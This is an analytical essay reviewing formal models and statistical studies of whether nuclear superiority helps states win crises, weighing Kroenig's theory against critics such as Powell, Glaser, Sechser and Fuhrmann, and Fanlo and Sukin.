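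If the large force carries a 1 per cent risk of nuclear war, A should send it. If the risk is 1.5 per cent, A should send the small force instead, even though it will probably lose.

Powell's main result is that a challenger uses less military power when the defender is more likely to be the more resolved side. He also finds that when extra force adds more risk, very violent conflicts become less likely and smaller ones more likely. This is his version of the stability-instability paradox, the idea that states feel freer to fight conventional wars when neither could gain from a nuclear one. His model complicates any test of nuclear superiority, because the winner of a crisis may have had better conventional options as well as more resolve.

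Schram replies that more force does not always mean more risk. A war between evenly matched armies tends to last longer, and a longer war leaves more time for accidents and mistakes. In Schram's model, the probability that a war ends in a nuclear exchange is

n / (n + α / (p(1 − p)))

where p is the defender's chance of winning the conventional war, n is the rate at which the war might turn nuclear, and α sets how quickly it would otherwise end. If n is 0.1 and α is 1, the probability is about 2.4 per cent when the two armies are evenly matched. If the defender has a 90 per cent chance of winning, the war ends sooner and the probability falls to about 0.9 per cent. A weak defender that strengthens its army until it matches the challenger's would raise the nuclear risk, but one that goes on to overtake the challenger would lower it again.

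Schram uses this result to explain why the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian Revolution of 1956 so forcefully when a long conflict might have drawn in the West. He argues that Powell's model fits the restraint in the 1999 Kargil War between India and Pakistan better than it fits Hungary. But Schram assumes that a massive attack is no more likely to turn nuclear on any given day than a small one. If a sudden, overwhelming attack is more frightening, the result could reverse, a possibility he leaves for later research. His model also excludes disputes so important that a state would deliberately start a nuclear war, so it cannot show that a quick victory that threatened a rival's survival would be safe.

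The danger of escalation can also weaken a defender's threat. A government that fears a small war will turn nuclear may decide not to fight for an ally. In Schram's model, it may therefore need a larger conventional army to make its chance of winning high enough to justify fighting. This would help explain why President Eisenhower found it difficult to replace conventional forces with nuclear weapons.

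A state can manage the trade-off by deliberately limiting the fighting. *Threading the Needle* describes limits on where a state fights, what it attacks, how many forces it uses and how long the operation lasts. For instance, a state might avoid its rival's submarine bases so that the rival does not fear losing its ability to retaliate. But these limits also make it harder to win, and a state that expects to lose the limited fight has little to threaten with. Opportunities for this kind of coercion should therefore be rare, according to the article.

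## How could superiority make a state accept more risk?

A state can make nuclear war less likely by limiting the fighting, and it can also try to make such a war less damaging to itself. Theorists of brinkmanship had usually assumed that nuclear war would ruin both sides equally, so one side would accept more risk than the other only if the two had different stakes. In Kroenig's model, d, the payoff from nuclear war, can differ between the two states, and the state that would suffer less then has more resolve.

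In his reply to critics in Goldgeier and colleagues, Kroenig explains why a larger arsenal should reduce a state's losses. A state with more warheads can destroy more of its rival's weapons before they are launched. It also gives the rival more targets, and a missile fired at a silo cannot hit a city. A superior state also usually faces a rival that has fewer weapons to begin with. Superiority here means lower expected losses, and Kroenig treats warhead numbers only as a convenient measure of it.

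Kroenig therefore hypothesizes that the superior state is more likely to win a nuclear crisis, and that its chances improve as its advantage grows. Stakes still affect the outcome in his theory, but they don't determine it alone.

Kroenig compares this to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. In an interview with Weiner, in *Rethinking U.S. Nuclear Strategy*, he said that the smaller car might be expected to swerve first even if a crash would be bad for both. Because the United States may have to play on behalf of dozens of allies, he said, it chooses to drive "a Hummer and not a Prius". T. Negeen Pegahi, a scholar of nuclear strategy, asks in her review for Goldgeier and colleagues why a driver would more readily risk death just because her car would cost less to repair. The comparison supports Kroenig's argument only if the driver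 of the larger car is more likely to survive, which is the point in dispute.

### What would halving the damage do?

Take state A from the earlier example, which values winning at 10, submitting at −10 and nuclear war at −1,000. Its resolve, R, is about 2 per cent. If A finds a way to halve the damage it would suffer, d becomes −500:

R = (w − s) / (w − d) = 20 / 510 ≈ 3.9%

Doubling A's stakes had exactly the same effect. Smaller and larger reductions in damage give very different results:

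| Reduction in damage to A | d | R |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1,000 | 2.0% |
| 10% | −900 | 2.2% |
| 50% | −500 | 3.9% |
| 90% | −100 | 18% |
| 99% | −10 | 100% |

A 10 per cent reduction hardly changes how much risk A will accept, but a 99 per cent reduction, which would amount to a disarming advantage, makes war no worse for A than submitting.

A can also gain by making war worse for B. If B has the same payoffs that A started with, and A builds warheads that don't protect A but increase B's losses by half, B's d falls to −1,500 and its R to about 1.3 per cent. Pegahi asks whether leaders care about their own losses or about how those losses compare with the enemy's. In the formula, each leader considers only their own country's losses, but the comparison matters because the side with the lower R gives way first. Kroenig gives her much the same answer.

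Superiority can therefore make up for lower stakes. If B cares twice as much as A about the dispute, A can match the risk B will accept by halving its own losses. Kroenig thinks this matters most to the United States, because the United States protects allies that are much closer to its rivals than to it. *This Is Why America Needs Tons of Nuclear Weapons*, in The National Interest, explains his reasoning that the United States almost always has less at stake in these disputes than Russia or China, so it should lose every time if stakes alone decided them. But the theory of the nuclear revolution attributes US wins to the fact that the United States has often been defending the status quo.

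### How much damage could a larger arsenal prevent?

The two theories therefore disagree about how much real arsenals change leaders' judgment of d. According to The National Interest, Kroenig estimates in his 2018 book that a Russian first strike would hit 131 American cities and cause 70 million casualties. He estimates that if the United States had already attacked Russia's nuclear forces, Russian retaliation would hit 12 cities and cause 28 million casualties.

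He also considers an American arsenal much smaller than today's. Russian retaliation for an American attack would then cause 82 million casualties, more than a Russian first strike would cause now. More Russian weapons would survive the attack, and Russia would need fewer of them for targets such as missile silos.

Pegahi points out that Kroenig counts the whole population of every city hit as "casualties", rather than estimating the dead and injured. She also shows that the choice of measure can reverse the result. Suppose a war would cause 34 million casualties in a country of a billion people and 33 million in a country of 100 million. By Kroenig's count the smaller country has the advantage, although it would lose a third of its people and the larger one about 3 per cent.

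The choice of measure matters just as much for the Russian estimates. Suppose d is −1,000 for a Russian first strike and the other payoffs are the same as A's. If an American president counts casualties, an American counterforce attack would reduce the damage by 60 per cent and raise R from 2 to about 5 per cent. If the president counts cities, the attack would reduce the damage by 91 per cent and raise R to nearly 20 per cent. If the president thinks that losing a dozen large cities would destroy the country anyway, R stays close to 2 per cent.

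The lower estimate also assumes that the United States strikes first, but Russia might strike first in a crisis that gets out of control. A president who thought either was equally likely would expect 49 million casualties, not 28 million.

Fitzsimmons (2018), in *The Logic of American Nuclear Strategy (Book Review)*, objects that Kroenig simulates only all-out wars in which each side fires its entire arsenal at the other's homeland. Strategists now worry more about limited regional wars, some of which might not touch either homeland. Kroenig argues in the book that even a limited nuclear war could grow into a larger one, so leaders would still consider the worst case. Preble and Ruiz complain that proposals for superiority assume that rivals will do nothing to escape their disadvantage. If Russia responded by building more missiles or hiding them better, much of the reduction in d would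 disappear.

### Is a larger attack much worse than a large one?

Glaser accepts Kroenig's estimates for small attacks but thinks they understate the harm from large ones. The usual method is to draw a circle around each explosion and count the people the blast would kill at once. This leaves out fire, fallout and the social collapse that Glaser thinks could follow. If the smaller of two attacks would be enough to cause that collapse, many of the people it appears to spare would die anyway, and the rest would have wretched lives.

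Climate effects could reduce the difference further. Glaser cites research finding that smoke from a large nuclear war would cool the earth for more than a decade and greatly increase deaths. Kroenig replies that newer modelling finds no such "nuclear winter", but the 2018 study he cites examined a regional nuclear exchange, so it is weak evidence about a war between the United States and Russia.

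Kroenig's main reply is that Glaser has not justified a threshold beyond which extra damage stops mattering. Millions of people would survive an attack with tens or hundreds of weapons, he argues, and officials have a duty to protect them. Law & Liberty's *The Long Nuclear Peace* quotes Kroenig's book as saying that twenty detonations would be worse than one, and that fifty "would be worse still". He also asks what fixed level of risk leaders would accept beyond that threshold, and argues that it can't be zero because the superpowers ran some risk of nuclear war at the height of the Cold War.

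The last argument does little to weaken Glaser's position. If d stops falling at −1,000 no matter how many more weapons arrive, A's R is about 2 per cent whether the Soviet Union has 5,000 warheads or 30,000. A would still run risks, and larger ones over more important disputes.

Kroenig's argument is stronger when he asks where the threshold lies. Glaser acknowledges he knows of no comprehensive public study of social collapse after attacks of different sizes, and he calls for one. Without such a study, nobody can say whether additional damage stops mattering after 50 explosions or 500. Additional damage may also never stop mattering entirely, in which case superiority would keep some value, but less than casualty counts suggest.

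Fitzsimmons asks whether a leader would ever think a dispute worth 50 million American deaths but not 70 million. He finds this hard to believe, and notes that Kroenig's book has no example of an American leader reasoning this way. The theory requires less than this, because a leader in a crisis accepts only a chance of those deaths. With A's payoffs, reducing the toll from 70 million to 50 million raises R from 2 to about 2.8 per cent. But a leader who cannot tell a 2 per cent risk from a 2.8 per cent risk will probably behave the same way in both cases.

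Kroenig uses officials' actions as evidence. In 1979, when the Soviet Union had more than 20,000 nuclear weapons, Harold Brown, by then secretary of defense, told Congress that he still considered it important to target Soviet nuclear forces to limit damage to the United States and its allies. This is good evidence that officials cared about the difference between a terrible outcome and a worse one, but weaker evidence that they would have run more risk in a crisis because of it.

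Glaser complains that the logic was already well known, citing a 2016 article in which he and the physicist Steve Fetter wrote that being able to limit damage from a Chinese attack could give the United States a bargaining advantage. Kroenig takes the complaint as praise, arguing that if mutual vulnerability is only a special case, teachers should present his theory as the general one. He defends his originality by saying that Powell had explicitly denied that the nuclear balance matters in brinkmanship, and that nobody had tested the claim in a book-length study.

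Kroenig goes further and says Glaser concedes that none of America's current rivalries, even with Russia, is a case of mutual assured destruction. Glaser wrote only that this was arguably true "according to Kroenig's calculations", because 12 cities is fewer than the usual standard for assured destruction requires. The exchange narrows their disagreement about Russia. Superiority could matter under Glaser's own theory if an American attack could hold Russian retaliation to 12 cities. But if hundreds of Russian warheads would still arrive, Kroenig needs to show that leaders distinguish between very large attacks.

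### Why would the weaker side enter a crisis?

Governments usually have a rough idea of how their arsenals compare. If superiority makes a state more resolved, an inferior state can see that it will probably lose, so it should stay out of the crisis. Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, shows that this holds even when neither side knows exactly how resolved the other is, as long as both know which is more resolved.

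Kroenig accepts part of this. He told Weiner that rivals are less likely to challenge a superior state. According to a US Air Force reading guide to *The Logic of American Nuclear Strategy*, he also considers a clear imbalance more stable than parity, because both sides can see who would probably win. Yet China started a crisis with the Soviet Union in 1969, and Pakistan started one with India in 1999, although each had the weaker arsenal. Kroenig calls these cases outliers and says his theory is probabilistic.

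In the model, an inferior state may still enter a crisis because stakes are much harder to observe than arsenals. Suppose A is superior, with a d of −500, while B's is −1,000. If they care equally about the dispute, A's R is 3.9 per cent and B's is 2 per cent. If A's stakes are only a quarter of B's, A's R is about 1 per cent and B is more resolved. B cannot see how much A cares, so it may reasonably enter the crisis if it thinks the second case is likely enough. Leaders can also misjudge the arsenals, and Pegahi says that Pakistan's leaders have often underestimated India.

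Inferior states that enter crises will therefore tend to be those with unusually high stakes, or with reason to think their rival does not care much. The others will give way earlier, perhaps by never making a demand. Downes and Glaser raised this selection problem. Superiority could have most of its effect before a crisis begins, so the superior side might win only slightly more than half of the crises that occur. Such a result would be consistent with Kroenig's theory but would not be much evidence for it.

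### Can a state become safer from attack but more likely to suffer one?

A clear imbalance in arsenals does not always make one side clearly more resolved. If the superior state cares much less about a dispute, this may roughly offset its nuclear advantage, and neither side can be sure who will give way. Powell examined a case of this kind after President George W. Bush ordered the deployment of a national missile defence in December 2002.

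In Powell's model, a small nuclear state has started a dispute, and the United States decides whether to intervene. If it does, the small state decides whether to resist. If neither backs down, they compete in risk-taking. Missile defence does not stop the small state from launching an attack, but it reduces the expected damage. Powell uses e for the effectiveness of the defence, from 0 for a useless system to 1 for a perfect one. The expected payoff from an attack becomes (1 − e)d, and American resolve becomes

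R = (w − s) / (w − (1 − e)d)

Missile defence works through the same mechanism as a larger arsenal does in Kroenig's theory. As the defence improves, the United States becomes more likely to intervene and the small state less likely to resist. Powell finds that these effects are very small unless the defence is very good.

In Powell's example, the small state is clearly the more resolved when the United States has no defence, so the United States does not press hard and the risk of war is low. A moderately good defence brings the two sides' resolve closer together. Each then has more reason to hope that the other will yield, and the chance of a nuclear attack on the United States rises. The chance falls only when the defence is good enough to make the United States clearly the more resolved. Powell calculates that the defence must be "virtually flawless" before an attack becomes less likely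 than with no defence.

The chance that a weapon gets through also rises before it falls. Suppose that without a defence there is a 0.5 per cent chance of an attack. A defence that stops half of all attacks encourages the United States to press harder, which raises the chance of an attack to 1.5 per cent. The chance of an attack that gets through is now 0.75 per cent, up from 0.5 per cent. Even a president who knows exactly how well the defence works may decide that the extra risk is worth taking.

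Real missile defences were far from flawless. The reported design requirement was 95 per cent effectiveness against a small attack. William Perry, a former defence secretary, thought the system might reach 80 to 90 per cent on a test range within a few years but would do much worse in use.

Even a very good defence may not help if the small state's government is fighting for survival. If its leaders value winning at 10, being overthrown at −500 and nuclear war at −1,000, their R is about 50 per cent. An American government with A's payoffs would have to eliminate about 97 per cent of the expected damage to reach the same R. Powell concludes that a small nuclear state could probably deter the United States from trying to overthrow its regime unless American defences were almost perfect.

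His result depends on which side is more resolved at the start. In his missile defence calculations, he assumed that the United States was 90 per cent confident that its adversary would accept a risk of at least 10 per cent, though he called his numbers only suggestive. If the United States were already the more resolved side, better protection would widen the gap and could make war less likely. Kroenig's claim that superiority brings stability is most plausible in this case.

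R is also still only an upper limit on the risk a state runs. In Powell's model, if each side sees an even chance that the other's resolve is 10 per cent or less, a state with a resolve of 10 per cent runs a risk of only about 1.5 per cent.

Powell still finds that missile defence raises the United States' average payoff, because the country gets its way more often and would suffer less in a war. A government could reasonably accept more leverage over its rival even if it might also become more likely to lose a city.

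## Do states with larger arsenals win more crises?

In 2013 Kroenig tested his hypothesis on 20 crises between nuclear-armed states from 1945 to 2001, drawn from the International Crisis Behavior (ICB) dataset. States with more warheads than their opponents won 54 per cent of the time, and states with fewer won 15 per cent.

The percentages are shares of directed pairs, not crises. A directed pair is one state's experience of a crisis with one opponent. The Cuban missile crisis gives two directed pairs, the United States against the Soviet Union and the reverse. The Berlin Wall crisis of 1961 gives six, because Kroenig paired the Soviet Union separately with the United States, Britain and France. The 20 crises contain 26 pairs of opponents, which make 52 directed pairs. The superior side won in 14 of the 26 pairs and the inferior side won in 4.

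The ICB researchers class each state's outcome as victory, compromise, stalemate or defeat, so a crisis need not have a winner. Kroenig counted only victory as success, meaning that the state achieved its basic goals. These definitions explain an early misunderstanding. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III*, wrote that the superior and inferior sides in his data prevailed at similar rates. Kroenig (2013), in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority for Crisis Bargaining, Part IV*, correctly replied that superior states won only about half the time, but inferior states won far less often. He found that at least one superior state achieved its goals in 55 per cent of crises, and at least one inferior state did so in 20 per cent.

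Kroenig also used a probit regression, which estimates how several factors affect the chance of a yes-or-no outcome. After he controlled for conventional strength, second-strike capability, stakes and other factors, moving from inferiority to superiority raised a state's estimated chance of winning from 6 to 64 per cent. In a later book chapter, *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, he wrote that superior states are over ten times more likely to achieve their goals. That ratio matches the model's estimates, but in the raw counts superior states won three and a half times as often as inferior ones.

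Kroenig wrote that he had expected superiority not to matter, was surprised by the correlation, and then spent several months working out a theory to explain it. This makes it unlikely that he went looking for the result. But because he developed the theory after seeing the pattern in these 20 crises, they are a weaker test of it than a fresh set of crises would be.

### How strong is the correlation?

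The two directed pairs from a single confrontation are not independent. Once we know that the United States got Soviet missiles out of Cuba, learning that the Soviet Union failed to keep them there adds little. Sechser and Fuhrmann compared Kroenig's method to an exit poll that lists every voter twice, once as voting for one candidate and once as voting against the other. Kroenig replied that scholars normally study each participant separately because they would otherwise lose the cases in which both sides win or neither does. The second observation adds some information, but much less than another crisis would.

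Kroenig allowed for this by clustering his standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of his estimates. Clustering groups related observations so that the calculation does not treat them as separate evidence. Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev (2013), in *Survivability not Superiority*, reran his model and found that the grouping variable was wrong. It sorted the observations into 17 groups when there should have been 26, one for each pair of opponents. Correcting it made the standard error for nuclear superiority about 43 per cent larger.

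They then recalculated the p-value, which is the probability of seeing an association at least this strong if superiority made no difference. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. Kroenig's original p-value was 0.003, but with the right groups it was about 0.04. The usual formula still understates uncertainty when there are so few groups, and with a stronger correction for small samples the p-value was about 0.07.

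The rise in the p-value from 0.003 to 0.04 or 0.07 matters more than which side of the conventional 0.05 threshold it falls on. By the original calculation, chance would produce an association this strong about once in 300 attempts, and by the strictest one about once in 14. That is still some evidence for Kroenig, but it is much weaker than the "strong and unambiguous" finding he reported. When Higgins and colleagues used the stronger correction and left out one crisis at a time, the p-value fell below 0.05 only without the Angola War.

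A more serious problem is that states with superior nuclear arsenals nearly always had stronger conventional forces too. Higgins and colleagues found only two exceptions, the Angolan and Afghan crises between the United States and the Soviet Union. Kroenig found that conventional superiority did not predict victory among nuclear-armed states, and thought this made sense because conventional forces might matter less between them. But because the two advantages almost always occurred together, there are very few cases that can separate their effects. Conventional superiority and democracy together predict nuclear superiority perfectly. To isolate the effect of warheads, we would want cases such as a democracy with stronger conventional forces than its opponent but a smaller nuclear arsenal. Kroenig's data contain none, so the model can only extrapolate how such a state would have done. When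 Higgins and colleagues measured conventional superiority as a yes or no instead of a share of capabilities, the effect of nuclear superiority was no longer statistically significant.

They found that a second-strike capability predicted victory more reliably than superiority did. Second-strike capability was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level in all but two of the versions of the model they compared. They reason that a state whose weapons might not survive an attack has more to fear from escalation.

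This result fits the theory of the nuclear revolution better than Kroenig's. But the theories disagree about crises in which both states have a second-strike capability, and in those crises the capability cannot explain which state wins. Higgins and colleagues also call the finding tentative, since it comes from the same small set of cases.

### Which crises count, and who won them?

Higgins and colleagues proposed changing how Kroenig had treated eight crises:

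| Crisis | Proposed change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Korean War, 1950 | Soviet victory instead of stalemate | The United States failed to obtain North Korea's surrender |
| Berlin Wall, 1961 | Remove France | France had no usable arsenal until 1964 |
| Congo, 1964 | Remove | The United States was barely involved |
| Six-Day War, 1967 | Remove Israel | The CIA reported that Israel had no nuclear weapons yet |
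| Ussuri River, 1969 | Stalemate instead of Soviet victory | Chinese troops stayed on the disputed island |
| Taiwan Strait, 1995 | Stalemate instead of US victory | China may never have intended to invade |
| India and Pakistan, 1999 and 2001 | Neither side superior | Estimates of the two arsenals overlap |

Some of these changes are much easier to accept than others. Kroenig's own data gave France zero warheads in 1961, so it is hard to see how that pair belongs in a study of nuclear crises. The Korean change depends on which American goal one chooses. The United States did not conquer the North, but it achieved its original goal of saving the South.

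To test how much the disagreements mattered, Higgins and colleagues had a computer choose at random between the old and new treatment of each disputed case, rerun the regression, and repeat this 200 times. They could vary the odds of choosing the new treatment to reflect how much they trusted their own revisions. Even when they gave each revision only a 5 per cent chance of being right, superiority was no longer significant at the more lenient 10 per cent level. When they considered only the Korean and Ussuri changes, which restore the ICB researchers' own verdicts, the same result required a chance of about 50 per cent.

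The 5 per cent figure is weaker evidence against the correlation than it seems, since the p-value was already 0.07 before they changed any case, and a little more uncertainty was enough to push it past 0.10. The 50 per cent figure is more informative because it means that anyone who can't decide between Kroenig and the ICB researchers about two crises should also be unsure whether the correlation is real.

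Sechser and Fuhrmann also objected that the dataset records the Congo case as an American victory over the Soviet Union, even though the United States had demanded nothing of the Soviets and they had conceded nothing. In 1964 American aircraft carried Belgian paratroopers to the Congo, where they rescued hostages from Soviet-backed rebels, and the Soviets denounced the operation.

Sechser and Fuhrmann also criticised Kroenig for ignoring alliances. In their view, the Soviet Union won the Berlin Wall crisis although the United States had more warheads, so the crisis should count against his theory. But Kroenig also paired the Soviet Union separately with Britain and France, which had much smaller arsenals, so the crisis added four directed pairs that supported his theory. When Sechser and Fuhrmann took allies' arsenals into account, the effect of superiority disappeared.

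Kroenig replied by citing the Suez crisis of 1956, when Britain and France invaded Egypt without telling the United States. President Eisenhower pressed them to withdraw, as did the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who also made nuclear threats. Kroenig is right that crediting Britain with the American arsenal would be absurd here, because the United States opposed the invasion. But Sechser and Fuhrmann are right about Berlin, so no single rule for counting allies' arsenals will suit every crisis.

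He preferred to exclude states with a nuclear-armed protector, and reported that his main findings held when he did. Higgins and colleagues ran a similar test, excluding Britain and France. With the standard errors corrected, superiority was no longer statistically significant.

### Do nuclear-armed states make more effective threats?

Sechser and Fuhrmann studied threats instead of crises. Their fullest account is *Standoffs*, a chapter of their 2017 book. They used Sechser's dataset of 210 compellent threats from 1918 to 2001. In each, a state demanded a change in the status quo and threatened force if refused. A threat counted as a success only if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force.

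| Challenger | Threats that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Had nuclear weapons | 20% |
| Had no nuclear weapons | 32% |
| Had nuclear weapons when the target had none | 16% |
| All other challengers | 33% |

Nuclear-armed challengers succeeded somewhat less often than challengers without nuclear weapons, but only ten of their threats succeeded, so a few different outcomes would have noticeably changed their success rate. After controlling for conventional power, stakes and other factors, Sechser and Fuhrmann found no statistically significant difference between the two groups. They also tested the number of warheads, the ratio between the two sides' arsenals and the difference in arsenal size, and none of these predicted success.

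The political scientists Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal had reached the opposite conclusion in 2009. They wrote that having nuclear weapons "helps states to succeed in their confrontations with other states", even if they do not use them. Like Kroenig, they used ICB data, and much of the disagreement comes from the datasets' different definitions of success. In the Gulf War of 1991, an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, and many studies count this as a victory in the crisis. Sechser and Fuhrmann count it as a failure, because Iraq rejected the ultimatum and the coalition had to fight. Their definition is better for measuring coercion, because a successful threat makes war unnecessary. They also cite an analysis that found no coercive threat in roughly 85 per cent of the ICB observations.

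In his first response, Kroenig (2013) argued that the results were too strange to trust. He counted 10 models, of the 29 in their online appendix, in which nuclear weapons made a challenger significantly less likely to succeed. In others, conventionally weak states appeared to make more successful threats than strong ones. He thought a new dataset should broadly agree with established ones, and suspected that something in this one favoured weak states.

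Sechser and Fuhrmann replied that scholars should judge data by how they were collected, not by whether the results are welcome. They said that weak states have good reasons to resist threats, such as building a reputation for toughness. Kroenig pointed out that this might explain why weak states are good at resisting threats, but not why they would be good at making them. That is a fair objection to their explanation but a poor reason to discard the data, and in the exchange he did not identify any threat that Sechser had coded wrongly.

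Kroenig also doubted that anyone could reliably separate compellence from deterrence. In October 1962, the United States was practising deterrence if the status quo was a Cuba without Soviet missiles, but compellence if the missiles were already part of the status quo. He preferred to study every serious confrontation between nuclear-armed states, which avoids this difficult judgement but also includes cases like the Congo.

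The larger limitation of the threat data is that they provide little evidence about mutual vulnerability. *Standoffs* lists about 40 failed threats by nuclear-armed states, but only four had nuclear-armed targets, and three of those were Soviet threats to China. Most of the threats against non-nuclear states resemble the American demand that North Korea release the captured ship USS *Pueblo* in 1968, or South Africa's demands that its neighbours stop supporting anti-apartheid rebels. Few people would have expected a nuclear attack in either case.

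These cases are hard for both theories to explain, because both predict that superiority should help most against a rival that cannot retaliate. Sechser and Fuhrmann explain the failures by arguing that nuclear weapons are useless for seizing a town or freeing hostages, and that using them would do the attacker far more diplomatic and economic harm than such disputes are worth. If so, nuclear threats are hard to believe even when the target cannot retaliate.

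Sechser and Fuhrmann also looked for signs of brinkmanship. Nuclear-armed challengers mobilised or displayed military force in 78 per cent of cases and other challengers did so in 74 per cent, not a significant difference. This is good evidence that nuclear weapons do not make states generally more aggressive when they threaten others. It is weaker evidence against Kroenig's theory, because moving troops near a small non-nuclear country creates almost no risk of nuclear war.

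By Sechser and Fuhrmann's measure of difficulty, nuclear-armed states made threats in easier disputes than other states did. Fifty-one per cent of demands by nuclear-armed challengers concerned territory or the target's leadership, compared with 72 per cent for other challengers. This counts against the objection that nuclear-armed states choose harder disputes, in which any threat would be likely to fail. The results also did not change significantly when Sechser and Fuhrmann used a model that jointly estimated the chance of a threat being made and its chance of success.

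### Does a bigger advantage help more?

If superiority works as Kroenig describes, a state with ten times as many warheads as its rival should do better than one with 10 percent more. Fanlo and Sukin (2023) found the opposite in *The disadvantage of nuclear superiority*. They used ICB crises up to 2010 and tested how the results changed as they raised the gap required to count one side as superior.

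*When Nuclear Superiority Isn't Superior* (Sukin, Carnegie Endowment, 2023) finds that the answer depends on how superiority is defined. If one extra warhead counts as superiority, superiority is associated with victory, as Kroenig found. If superiority requires at least twice as many warheads as the opponent, the association disappears. In crises where one arsenal was at least eighteen times the size of the other, the weaker side deterred its adversary 82 per cent of the time. States with at least fifty times as many warheads as their opponents always failed, with one arguable exception, the Soviet Union's success against France in the Berlin Wall crisis.

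Fanlo and Sukin repeated the analysis with six ways of coding the crises, including one that grouped allies together and one that followed Kroenig's treatment of Korea and the Ussuri River. They consistently found that a very large advantage did not help. This is a serious problem for Kroenig's claim that a state's chances improve as its lead grows. The correlation he found seems to depend on crises between states with similar arsenals, where it is hardest to say which side was superior in any useful sense. In 1979, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union had roughly the same number of weapons.

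The exact percentages deserve less weight because fewer crises remain each time the threshold rises, and a figure of 82 per cent could represent as few as nine cases out of eleven. That figure is also not the weaker side's rate of victory, since a state can stop its adversary from winning without achieving its own goals.

Fanlo and Sukin explain their result by selection. A vastly weaker state will usually concede before a crisis begins, unless conceding would also threaten its existence. Suppose a strong state has 100 disputes with a much weaker rival. The rival concedes quietly in 80 of them. The other 20 become crises because the rival's survival is at stake, and the strong state wins only 4 of these. The strong state gets its way in 84 of the 100 disputes, but someone who studies only the crises will see it lose or draw 16 of the 20.

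In the Carnegie essay, Sukin warns that an American nuclear build-up could backfire. The crisis data support that warning only weakly, because they leave out disputes in which a weaker state chose not to resist.

### Does superiority prevent crises?

Superiority may also affect who starts crises, since Kroenig expects rivals to challenge a superior state less often.

Suh (2023), in *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises*, tested whether having the superior arsenal makes a state's nuclear-armed opponents less likely to start a crisis with it. Using new data on strategic nuclear forces, he found that it did not, and the result held when he measured the nuclear balance in several ways.

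Suh's finding weakens one defence of Kroenig's theory, which is that superiority helps mainly by discouraging challenges before a crisis starts. If it discouraged them strongly, superior states should have faced fewer. But crises between nuclear powers are so rare that a modest effect could easily go undetected. A superior state might also make more demands, as the United States does in Powell's model of missile defence, and so give its rivals more reasons to start a crisis.

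The number of challenges also does not measure how often weaker states give way. In the example with 100 disputes, the rival's 80 concessions are responses to the strong state's demands. They would not appear in a list of crises that the rival started, or in any other list of crises.

### What can twenty crises establish?

The 20 crises provide little evidence, as a comparison with coin tosses shows. By Kroenig's count, a superior state achieved its goals in 11 of them and an inferior state in 4. If no crisis belongs to both groups, 15 crises had a winner on one side only. A fair coin tossed 15 times would give a split at least as uneven as 11 to 4 about 12 per cent of the time. If the Ussuri River crisis is recoded as a stalemate and Korea as a Soviet victory, the split is 10 to 5, and a coin would give one at least that uneven about 30 per cent of the time. Kroenig's regression takes more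 into account, but it relies on the same crises, and the two disputed verdicts make a large difference to either method.

More cases would help, but new ones are infrequent. Kroenig's data stop in 2001 and Fanlo and Sukin's in 2010, so neither set covers the 2019 confrontation between India and Pakistan, which followed an attack at Pulwama in Kashmir and, according to South Asian Voices' *The Start of a New Race for Nuclear Superiority?*, involved threats of escalation. Adding it would again raise the difficulty of deciding which country had the stronger arsenal.

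Better measures of superiority might help more than additional cases. The main tests measure superiority by counting warheads, a practice Logan (2022) criticises in *The Nuclear Balance Is What States Make of It*. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States had about eight times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union. Yet *Contrasting Views on How to Code a Nuclear Crisis* (2019) records a dispute among scholars over whether the United States had any military incentive to use nuclear weapons first. Since scholars disagree about even this crisis, the best documented one, a warhead ratio will not settle whether a state had such an incentive in other crises.

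Superiority is not decisive, since the superior side failed to win in 12 of Kroenig's 26 pairs. The statistics also make it hard to maintain that a larger lead reliably brings more success once a crisis has begun. But someone who already believed that superiority helps a little, or not at all, could reasonably still believe that after reading all these studies.

Even a much longer list of crises would not be a good test of whether a disarming advantage helps states win them. Fanlo and Sukin counted a state as having a second-strike capability if it had missile submarines, mobile missiles or nuclear-armed aircraft on continuous airborne alert, but a government could have these weapons and still doubt that they would survive a first strike.

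## What do the case histories show?

A count of crises records who won and how many warheads each side had, but not whether the leaders knew those numbers, discussed them or acted on them. In her review for Goldgeier and colleagues, Pegahi writes that if Kroenig is right, historians should find leaders of the stronger state mentioning their nuclear advantage when they explain why they pressed hard, and leaders of the weaker state mentioning their disadvantage when they explain why they gave way.

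Case histories can also show that a government never made its threat clear. In October 1969 President Nixon put American nuclear forces on alert for more than two weeks and had B-52s carrying nuclear weapons circle over the polar ice. He hoped the Soviet Union would press North Vietnam to settle the war. But he wanted to hide the alert from the American public, so he kept it small, and he never clearly connected it with Vietnam. Soviet leaders had to guess what it meant. A dataset might list this as a failed nuclear threat, but it provides almost no evidence of how they would have responded to a threat they understood.

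Richard Betts surveyed the nuclear threats of the Cold War in *Nuclear Blackmail and Nuclear Balance* (1987) and found that neither the balance of forces nor the balance of resolve was enough to explain the results. The Berlin crises of 1958 and 1961 are an example. Khrushchev demanded that Western troops leave West Berlin even though the United States had far more nuclear weapons, which is hard to explain if the balance of forces decides such disputes. He then extended his deadlines and finally dropped them. Resolve explains that outcome better, because the Western powers were defending what they already held. But Khrushchev probably would not have tried twice if their resolve had been obvious beforehand.

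Sechser and Fuhrmann examined nineteen episodes of nuclear brinkmanship in their 2017 book, and readers disagree about how many succeeded. In *Roundtable XI-15* (Trager, Beardsley and colleagues, 2020), which discusses the book, the political scientist Nina Tannenwald counts nine failures and ten successes. Downes and Glaser, in *Compelling with the Bomb?*, a 2024 draft of their 2026 article, say that only about half a dozen of the nineteen were nuclear threats meant to change an opponent's behaviour, and that most of those failed. Much of the disagreement probably comes from cases in which a state got something it wanted but Sechser and Fuhrmann doubt that nuclear weapons were the reason. Sechser and Fuhrmann concede some success in Cuba in 1962 and in the Soviet dispute with China in 1969, though they call the second "feeble".

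Another reviewer, Dan Reiter, asks whether Sechser and Fuhrmann mean that nuclear coercion never works or rarely works. He thinks it may be like a fire axe behind glass, useful only in dire circumstances. In their reply, they accept that it could work if a state had weak conventional forces, if its survival was at stake, or if leaders no longer expected an international backlash against using nuclear weapons. They give the hypothetical example of Pakistan threatening to strike New Delhi as Indian troops march on Islamabad.

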